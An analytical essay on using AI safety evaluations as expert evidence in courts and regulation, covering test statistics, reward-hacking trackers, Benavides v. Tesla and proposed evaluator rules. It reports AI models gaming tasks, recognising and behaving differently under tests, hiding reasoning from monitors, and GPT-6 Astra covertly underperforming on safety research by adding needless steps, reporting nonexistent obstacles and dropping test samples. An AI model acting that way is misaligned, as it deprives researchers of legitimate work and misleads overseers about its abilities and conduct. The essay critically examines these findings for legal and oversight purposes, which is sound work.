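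Evaluators often run each scenario many times, and this changes the calculation. Suppose the 300 conversations were 12 repeats of 25 scenarios, and the model always did the same thing each time it met a scenario. The other 11 repeats would add no information, so the expert would really have 25 observations:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 11 per cent of uses, although the expert can still truthfully report zero failures in 300 runs.

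Real models usually fall between these extremes. The correlation between repeats, ρ, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and the 300 runs are equivalent to roughly 300 / (1 + 11ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, that is about 94 runs and the bound is about 3 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 46 runs and the bound is about 6 per cent.

The expert can't estimate ρ, the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario, from a test with no failures, because the outcome never varied. The best substitute is probably an estimate from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. If its failures were concentrated in a few scenarios, the expert should assume that repeated runs add little evidence.

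Even the 11 per cent bound is valid only if the 25 scenarios are a random sample of the situations users create. A few researchers usually write such scenarios, and the bound doesn't cover any kind of conversation they leave out. More varied scenarios would help, especially ones drawn at random from real conversations, but more repeats of the same scenarios would not.

### Cross-examining the Gray Swan tracker

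Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker at the start of December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without doing the task. Reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent.

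Suppose OpenAI's expert tells a jury that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 0.8 per cent of the time. A careful opponent would start with the fact that Gray Swan's test had 25 scenarios. If Gray Swan had run each scenario once and marked it pass or fail, the lowest score above zero would be 4 per cent, so it must have repeated scenarios or given partial marks. The model could have cheated in 20 per cent of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, or in 0.8 per cent of the runs of every scenario. A company that wants to use the model for one kind of work needs to know which, and the average doesn't show it.

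The gap of 3.3 percentage points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude is also fragile. With 25 scenarios, a single one in which Claude cheated in about 83 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra never did would account for the whole difference (3.3 × 25 ≈ 83). By contrast, Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios to average 50.9 per cent. An expert could safely say that Grok cheated far more than either of the other two, but should be much more careful about ranking those two.

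Another test, CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in October, gave different results. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model, with an 11 per cent probability of cheating, and the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must therefore have scored 39 per cent or worse, although GPT-6.2 Astra may be too new to have been included. Both tests put Grok near the bottom. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. An opponent should therefore ask what instructions the tested models had.

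A low cheating rate can also be alarming in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* notes that, according to Gray Swan's report, the target should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a model cheats on 0.8 per cent of independent opportunities, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is about 55 per cent.

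The tracker's figures for hidden instructions need the same care. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent is the rate at which attackers succeeded "within 15 attacks". If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 100 attacks would succeed at least once about 14 per cent of the time. An expert who cites the 2.3 per cent without the number of attacks is therefore giving an incomplete result.

None of this makes the tracker bad evidence. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model was the easiest to hijack. Nick Winter, a senior vice president at Gray Swan, said the field needs evidence "that can be verified and challenged", according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. For a court, that would mean disclosing the transcripts and the results for each scenario.

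### Models that recognise tests

The model with the lowest cheating rate also often seems to notice when it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Just as Pfungst had to hide the answers from the people questioning Clever Hans, an AI evaluator has to hide the test from the model, and this is getting harder.

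The blog pytholic collected figures on how well people and 2025-era models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that the judge rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.921, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.834 and GPT-4o 0.795. GPT-4o is the model in the Raine case, so an expert who relies on its pre-release tests should expect to be asked whether it could recognize them as tests. A good reply is that the researchers had asked the models to look for tests. A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice and behave the same.

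In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that several leading models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to their task. OpenAI then trained two of its own models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a rule against such behaviour, and covert actions fell about thirtyfold. The researchers did not want the models to notice they were being tested, but Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that they often did, which made it hard to say how much the models had improved.

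The problem is greater with GPT-6 Astra, which the newsletter Transformer described as remarkably aware of evaluations. This raises the possibility that it behaves well in order to pass. OpenAI found that it sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. But OpenAI points out that its evidence of the model evading monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to evade them, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a model that was only pretending could have passed many of the same tests. This is a fair criticism of a claim that the model is safe, though it isn't evidence that the model is pretending.

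Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and fails 5 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Only about 30 of 300 independent runs could then reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. If the model never recognised tests, that chance would be about one in five million. A result that would otherwise be very strong evidence of safety can therefore be weak evidence if the model recognises tests, even though the figures in the expert's report are the same.

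A failed test is generally stronger evidence than a passed one, because a model that misbehaves when it may suspect a test will probably misbehave in real use too. But in an obviously artificial exercise, a model might treat hacking as part of the game. The AI Security Institute's network was simulated, so an opponent could reasonably ask whether GPT-6 Astra had recognised this.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. An expert can reduce this problem by replaying real conversations, which look like ordinary use because they came from it, and by comparing test results with records of deployed use. The expert can also count how often the model mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Despite this problem, the expert can still say that the model "did not fail these tests", but to say that it "is safe", the expert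 needs evidence that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

### A model that did worse on safety research

A model can also spoil a test by doing less than it could. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preliminary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. A project to study sabotage by AI models stalled for days until a researcher switched to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

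The company then ran a controlled test. It wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. It used a hidden checklist to measure how much each model completed. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items under the safety label and about 16 per cent under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

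Opposing lawyers could accurately describe this as a difference of six percentage points or as the model doing nearly 40 per cent less work, so an expert should give both figures. The design is strong because the label was the only intended difference between the tasks.

OpenAI's explanation is less certain. The gap was still 5 points after researchers excluded runs where the model openly refused, and 4.7 points after they also excluded those where its reasoning stated a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when they excluded every run where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The company found no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits that view. But the last exclusion may also have removed the most sensitive tasks, so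 it shows a correlation between doubt and poor performance, not that one caused the other.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes two AI safety researchers on this behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, suggested that safety research resembles the requests a model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough for it to refuse outright. Neel Nanda responded to a similar defence by saying that a well-behaved model would tell the user it did not want to help. In court, the model's motive would matter less than its failure to disclose that it was underperforming, because most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misbehaviour.

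An expert who testifies that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to consider whether the model held back. The best approach is to test the same ability under several descriptions and report the highest score. An expert who had tried only the safety version of OpenAI's tasks would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

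The finding also affects experts who use AI agents to run their evaluations. In some of OpenAI's examples, Astra dropped test samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. If an expert had used Astra to test another model, the missing samples might have been the ones that model would have failed. The expert would need to compare the number of tests planned with the number completed, and to check some of the tests by hand. METR (2026) set a good example in its report on the Hugging Face break-in by disclosing that it had relied on AI agents and that its data lacked a small fraction of the activity under investigation.

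### Benavides v. Tesla

The most detailed ruling on safety experts and a deployed AI system concerns a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles an hour, then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

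On 26 June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on both sides' experts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), considering each opinion separately. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, testified for the plaintiffs. Ryan Harrington testified for Tesla.

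| Expert and evidence | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Cummings: Autopilot monitored drivers badly | Admitted | Moore had the car's logs, and Cummings had findings from federal investigators |
| Moore and Cummings: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Admitted | Tesla's manual described where it should work, and other makers had restricted similar systems |
| Moore and Cummings: the car should have warned the driver or braked | Admitted | Logs or video showed that it detected obstacles and did neither |
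| Moore: Tesla trained drivers inadequately | Barred | He did not say what training was missing or how it would have helped |
| Cummings: Tesla warned and trained drivers inadequately | Admitted | She used the driver's testimony, Tesla's own experts and its customer survey |
| Moore: "beta" (unfinished) software was dangerous | Barred | He did not explain what "beta" meant at Tesla or why it added risk |
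| Harrington: daytime tests of other cars at 25 miles an hour | Barred | The conditions were too different from the crash |
| Harrington: night-time tests of other cars at about 60 miles an hour | Admitted | They reproduced the conditions that mattered |

The rulings on training are the most useful for AI evaluators because two qualified experts offered nearly the same opinion and only one was allowed to give it. The judge allowed the opinion from Cummings, who cited a survey in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, and excluded the one from Moore, who offered little beyond a conclusion.

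Tesla had argued that Harrington's first tests were not an attempt to recreate the crash and only showed what the technology of 2019 could do. Bloom reasoned that every phase of testing had to resemble the collision, because each was meant to persuade the jury that no car could have avoided it. A developer might similarly describe a benchmark of short, polite conversations as general background. If its expert uses the benchmark to suggest that a model would not have harmed a particular user, Bloom's reasoning would require the test conversations to resemble that user's.

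Bloom was more lenient with Moore's opinion that suspending McGee from Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention would have prevented the crash. According to the car's logs, McGee had lost access for the rest of a drive 23 times in three months, and usually restored it within minutes by stopping and restarting the trip. This was good evidence that he disliked being without it. But Moore also relied on what he called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was not an empirical study, but let him use the conversations as part of his experience and left their weaknesses to cross-examination.

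That ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2023 amendment. Nobody could check whom Moore had asked or how he had put the question, and an AI evaluator who had not documented their conversations would be unable to answer most of a good cross-examiner's questions satisfactorily. The expert opinion probably deserved to be admitted anyway, because the logs supported it and Tesla later introduced a week-long suspension.

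In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the damages against Tesla were $43 million compensatory and $200 million punitive, and that in February 2026 the company lost its request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Tesla's appeal was still pending in November. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla argues McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect.

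### General and specific causation

That argument is about specific causation, which is whether a product caused a particular harm, rather than general causation, which is whether the product can cause that kind of harm. Joiner's experts had to connect PCBs with lung cancer in general. Engilis lost because his expert could not show that Roundup, rather than something else, had caused Engilis's cancer.

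Both of the plaintiffs' experts in Benavides admitted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, so Tesla called their opinions speculation. Bloom replied that an expert need not exclude every other possibility if there is a sound reason to think the defect more likely than not caused the injury. This is consistent with Engilis, where Schneider's method depended on eliminating other causes and he eliminated one without a reliable basis. Moore's method did not depend on eliminating other causes, and he could point to evidence of how McGee behaved. The facts of each crash still matter a great deal. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

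For chatbots, showing general causation might require a study of users, such as a comparison of suicide rates between teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night and similar teenagers who don't. If the first group's rate were R times the second's, and nothing else explained the difference, chatbot use would have caused (R − 1) / R of the deaths in the first group. At R = 1.5 this is a third, so an expert could not say from the study alone that the chatbot probably caused a particular death. At R = 3 it is two thirds. The appeal judges who excluded the Bendectin experts for the second time, in 1995, used similar reasoning and asked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Such a study would be difficult because lonely teenagers may use chatbots more and be at greater risk anyway.

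A safety evaluation measures a chatbot's replies, not their effect on the people who read them, so it can't supply R. It can show that the product regularly gave dangerous replies and that a different design would have produced fewer. The user's transcripts would show what the chatbot told that person, and a psychiatrist could testify about the effect. An evaluator who inferred the cause of a death from a failure rate alone would be leaving out most of the evidence.

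According to Legal Newsline, the judge who let the Soelberg estate's case continue wrote that two questions are not necessarily the same: whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and violence against others in a way that caused a mother's death, and whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's suicide. An evaluation of replies about self-harm might therefore help the son's estate but do little for the mother's.

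No court has yet ruled in the chatbot suits on whether a safety expert may testify. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III, might have produced the first such ruling, but the company, its founders and Google settled it and four other cases in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). New cases are at an early stage. In November a North Carolina couple's suit reached federal court in California, alleging that Gemini on a school laptop coached their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

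The closest guide is the litigation over social media and children, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers also oversees. In July she refused to exclude the states' damages expert (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Block States' Damages Expert In Addiction Trial*). In August she allowed the whistleblower Arturo Béjar to testify against Meta, despite the company's complaint that he had let messages with other insiders auto-delete. *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that she called the motion a "Hail Mary". Neither ruling settles how she would treat a chatbot evaluation, since one concerned damages and the other missing messages.

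Some plaintiffs may not need to prove that an evaluation was accurate. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects plaintiffs to argue that chatbot makers failed to warn users and withheld information, as plaintiffs did against social media companies. On that theory, even a rough internal test could matter as evidence of what the company had reason to suspect.

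### Should courts admit imperfect evaluations?

Opponents of admission reasonably worry that jurors may take "0.8 per cent" as a measurement of a fixed property, like a boiling point, when the figure depends on the scenarios, the instructions and the number of attempts. Under the 2023 amendment, judges should not leave a method's basic weaknesses to the jury.

If judges excluded every evaluation with the faults described here, hardly any would remain, and a family suing over a chatbot would have little evidence except its own transcripts. The developer could then call each dangerous reply a rare accident, and the family would struggle to show otherwise. Many of these faults are also easier to explain to a jury than the faults in a cancer study. A lawyer can ask how many scenarios an evaluation used, and jurors will understand that 25 give weaker evidence than 300.

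*Kumho* requires experts to be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work, which provides another argument for admitting safety evaluations. If a developer used a test to decide that a model was ready for release, it will struggle to argue that the same test is unreliable when an opponent's expert repeats it. The developer could answer that a cautious company may sensibly delay a launch because of evidence too weak to prove a claim in court. That answer works when a worrying result led to a delay, but much less well when the company relied on a good result to go ahead.

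Bloom's treatment of Harrington is a good model. She excluded the tests that did not match the crash and admitted the others. She also expected to tell jurors that the test cars had their driver assistance switched off, and to let them decide whether Autopilot had been fully on in McGee's car. A judge could similarly limit an expert's testimony about an evaluation to what it measured.

From the 300 conversations, the expert could tell the jury that this version of the chatbot, with its usual filters, gave no dangerous reply when 25 scenarios were run 12 times each, but not that the chatbot was safe. She would also have to say that the failure rate in similar situations could be as high as 11 per cent, and how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

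## How court standards could govern third-party testimony on AI

Judges can hold evaluators to a high standard because they can exclude careless claims. But most outside assessments of AI models go only to developers, regulators and legislators, who can act on a result without first deciding whether the method was reliable.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA listed covers the auditors' qualifications, and the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

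Court rules suggest five duties for an outside expert on AI:

- prove competence for the specific claim;
- disclose interests;
- keep records that let someone else repeat the work;
- give the opposing side access to the data and the system;
- appear for questioning.

American civil courts already impose versions of all five on experts that parties hire for a lawsuit. But almost none of them apply to an evaluator who publishes a report and never expects to testify.

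### Proposals for outside evaluators

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on private verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

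Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and only a federal judge could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains detailed rules for evaluators. Trahan has since proposed a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most advanced models.

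Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a company that signs it must use independent external evaluators for its riskiest models. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

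### The nearest rule to each duty, and its gaps

Rule 702 comes closest to requiring proof of competence for each claim, because a judge can admit one of an expert's opinions and exclude another, as Judge Bloom did in the Tesla case. But the rule applies only after somebody has sued. Under the FRONTIER text, evaluators would be checked earlier, when they apply for a licence. An applicant would have to describe its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and it would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete.

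The licence would cover the whole organisation, though, and the bill's catastrophic risks range from biological weapons to cyberattacks. An organisation might earn its licence through an excellent cyber team and then struggle to judge a biology test. A regulator could test evaluators on the kind of claim they want to make. It could give them ten models with known faults and ten without, and publish how many faults each evaluator found and how many false alarms it raised.

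The FRONTIER text is the best model for disclosing interests. Evaluators would report their funding sources, and the person responsible for each assessment would certify that the evaluator had no conflicts of interest. Large developers would also hire auditors to check that they follow their own safety policies. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on pay. However, under both proposals the developer would choose whom to hire, and an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. Rule 26, the American court rule, is narrower still. It requires experts to disclose what they earn from the case but not what they hope to earn from the developer afterwards.

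The FRONTIER text also comes closest on records. Licensed evaluators and the largest developers would keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and the regulator could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. But "materials supporting the report" might not include tests that the report left out, which an opponent would most want to see. The rule also would not clearly require a developer to keep a working copy of the model, which anyone would need to repeat the tests.

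The nearest rule on access is in the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person who makes a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

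The directive also requires the court to presume a defect when claimants have received the evidence and still can't prove their case because the technology is too complex, provided they show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and the harm. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

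The directive would have helped the families suing OpenAI, but it has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a newspaper or a regulator could not use it. They can claim only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury and medically recognised psychological damage. The directive does not cover products that reached the market before 9 December, such as GPT-4o. A family that wins a disclosure order also needs an expert to interpret the files, and the directive sets no standard for choosing one.

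The strictest rule on whether experts must appear for questioning comes from arbitration, in which the parties pay private decision-makers to settle a dispute. Many international arbitrators follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence. If a party asks to question the other side's expert and the expert does not appear, without a valid reason, the arbitrators must normally disregard the expert's report. The FRONTIER text requires the lead assessor's signature but not their testimony.

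Anthropic's draft bill might lead to more third-party testimony. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said its aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a model, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A judge would probably want to hear from the evaluator, but federal judges often relax the rules of evidence when asked for an urgent order, so a written statement might be enough.

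### How the setting changes what an expert owes

| Setting | Who screens the expert | What the other side can check | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal jury trial | The judge, under Rule 702 | The report, the data and sometimes the system | Deposition, then cross-examination |
| US regulator's formal hearing | A hearing officer, who mainly excludes irrelevant or repetitive evidence | Whatever the agency's rules allow | Cross-examination when the facts require it |
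| Legislature | The committee, when it chooses whom to invite | The written statement | A few minutes for each legislator |
| Arbitration | The arbitrators, who usually need not follow court rules | Whatever the arbitrators order | Normally, if a party asks |
| Inspection under a treaty | Governments, which can refuse particular inspectors | Sometimes a share of the samples | The inspected state comments on the findings |

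Agency hearings can admit expert opinions that no one else can check. In Biestek v. Berryhill (2019), a former construction worker applied for disability benefits. A vocational expert testified about how many jobs were available that he could still do, relying partly on her own private surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were confidential. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically prevent the agency from relying on her testimony. An AI regulator might similarly rely on testimony from an evaluator who refused to share her transcripts.

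The FRONTIER text would do better in hearings on emergency suspensions. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model, the developer could request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The process would take at most 30 days from the request, which is a short time to repeat a safety evaluation, although the alternative might be to leave a dangerous model running.

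Legislators can ask good questions but have little time to check the answers. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed. Estimates of compute depend on this kind of count. In court, an opposing lawyer would have had the shipping records and a deposition before asking. Loose rules for testimony matter less in a legislature, because legislators are usually deciding what the law should be, not whether a particular company broke it.

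Arbitration lets the parties choose an arbitrator who understands machine learning, but the hearing is usually private, and courts rarely overturn the result. A developer could lose one arbitration over a faulty safety test and then rely on the same test in another, against an opponent who doesn't know about the first.

Inspectors under an international agreement answer to governments, so the treaty has to replace cross-examination with physical checks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep part of every sample, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. An AI agreement could similarly have two laboratories re-run the same randomly chosen parts of a training run. If their results differed, both governments would know before either accused the other of cheating.

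### A disputed training run and a disputed safety result

Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, like the FRONTIER text, counts later reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward that total. A developer reports 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its new model and publishes an outside evaluator's finding that the model never helped with a cyberattack in 500 attempts.

The regulator alleges that the developer left out 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on rented chips, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. It also alleges that the evaluator made 800 attempts, that the model helped in 12 of them, and that the evaluator dropped 300 attempts, including all 12, at the developer's request.

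**Competence.** The regulator calls an engineer who has managed large training runs. She can testify about the rented chips. But she has never tested a model for cyberattacks, so the regulator needs another expert to say whether the evaluator had good reason to drop the 300 attempts.

The engineer owns shares in a competitor, and the evaluator is negotiating another contract with the developer. Neither tie should disqualify the witness, but whoever decides the case should know about both.

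**Records.** The rental company's logs confirm the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer says 1.2 × 10^25 of it went into a version it abandoned, which would put the released model at 9.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Saved copies of the model from each stage could have settled this, but the developer deleted them. The FRONTIER text would not have prevented the deletion, because its five-year rule covers evaluators' reports, not training records.

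The regulator has the burden of proof, so it could lose because of a gap in the evidence that the developer created. If the law had required developers to keep these copies, a court could fairly presume that all the computation went into the released model. Without such a law, the presumption would punish a company for routinely deleting files.

**Access.** The developer receives the engineer's calculations, and the regulator's cyber expert receives all 800 transcripts. The safety filters were off in 220 of the dropped attempts, which produced nine of the 12 failures. They were on in the other 80, which produced the remaining three. The evaluator could reasonably leave out the 220, since users would never have access to the model without its filters, but had no good reason to leave out the 80. The correct result is therefore three failures in 580 attempts, or about 0.5 per cent, not the developer's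 zero or the regulator's 1.5 per cent.

The lead assessor who signed the report may know only that the team called the 80 attempts invalid, so the person who removed them and whoever at the developer asked for the change have to appear and testify. Their testimony could decide whether the developer pays a penalty, because the FRONTIER text penalizes developers only for statements they know to be inaccurate and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

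If the evaluator could not produce the 300 missing transcripts, a judge applying Rule 702 would probably exclude the claim of zero failures, while a regulator following Biestek might accept it but give it less weight. A legislative committee might never learn that the 300 attempts existed.

### Cost, scarcity and trade secrets

The expensive duties, providing access and appearing to testify, would apply only when somebody relied on an assessment to win a penalty, block a model or defend a lawsuit. A nonprofit that assesses ten models a year would therefore not need to answer lawyers about all ten, which it could not afford. Keeping records is cheap if evaluators do it during the assessment, since 800 transcripts of 5,000 words each take up roughly 25 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Running a retired model again costs much more, so a judge should approve a fixed number of attempts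 instead of unlimited testing.

The scarcity of qualified experts is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five leading developers, a government-run service could be faster and more independent. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, but the government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts, usually for lower pay.

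Some rules also give developers a reason to be slow in helping evaluators qualify. Under the EU Code, a company that can't find a qualified evaluator may go without one. Under the FRONTIER text, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed evaluator until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. Both provisions are understandable, since developers can't hire evaluators who aren't available.

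The shortage of experts would be less severe if each expert had to be competent only in the specific claim they address. A statistician who has never built a language model can judge whether 25 scenarios support a claim about millions of users, and an electrical engineer can read a power meter. Strict rules cause the worst shortages when they require one person to be an expert on everything in the report. The FRONTIER text sensibly allows evaluators to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole.

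Developers have a good reason to limit who sees their models, but the FRONTIER text goes too far in letting them stop the auditors who check compliance with safety policies from taking notes or copying documents. An auditor who testified two years later would have little to rely on beyond memory and the final report, and an opposing lawyer would use that to challenge the testimony. By contrast, any restrictions on licensed evaluators would have to be narrow, and their reports would have to describe material limits on access. The simplest fix is to let auditors make copies that stay in a locked archive until a judge or regulator asks for them.

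### Captured evaluators and hidden evidence

An evaluator paid by developers may become too friendly to them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that a competitive market would help because the government could revoke the licence of an evaluator whose work proved unreliable. That threat is weak when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a careless evaluator could approve models for years before one failed badly enough for anyone to notice. Competition could make the problem worse if developers moved to whichever evaluator was easiest to please.

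Planted faults would expose a lax evaluator sooner. The regulator could also choose the evaluator while the developer paid, which would remove most of the evaluator's incentive to please the developer. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would not need a developer's business, but they could face political pressure, especially if the government was also the developer's customer.

The FRONTIER text would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for this protection, since few organisations would assess a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But questioning under oath would then be one of the few remaining checks on evaluators' work, so the bill should require them to testify when the government relies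 on their findings.

Plaintiffs' lawyers raise the most important objection to strict screening, that it protects whoever controls the evidence. It would be better to require the party that holds the records to keep and disclose them, and to presume against it if it does not, than to loosen the standard for a family's expert. With a looser standard, the jury would hear weak evidence from one side and strong evidence from the other.

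The EU directive creates a rebuttable presumption against a defendant that fails to disclose evidence. American federal judges usually need proof of bad intent before they presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, and intent is hard to prove when a company deletes data automatically. The European approach can be unfair to a small developer that loses files by accident, but that developer can still rebut the presumption with other evidence.

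### Licences, neutral panels and questioning experts together

A licence should help an evaluator qualify as an expert, just as a medical licence helps a physician, but nobody should need one to testify. If one were required, the government would control who could criticise the models it had approved, and an unlicensed professor who found a fault in a licensed evaluator's work could not tell the jury about it. This risk would be smaller under Anthropic's draft, but registration alone would not be evidence of skill. Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

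Neutral panels are better suited to questions that recur across many cases. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. In late 1998 they reported that the research did not support the plaintiffs' claim that the implants caused immune and connective-tissue diseases. Their work took about two years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. A standing panel would be quicker. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. The panels in the FRONTIER text would advise only on licences.

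A panel would also be good for re-running a test or part of a training run, since both sides could agree on the procedure beforehand. It would be less useful for finding what a developer left out. In the hypothetical case, the regulator found the 300 missing attempts because it was trying to prove that the developer had misled people. A neutral panel might have checked the 500 published attempts, found no errors and stopped there. This is the best reason to keep party-appointed experts, despite their bias.

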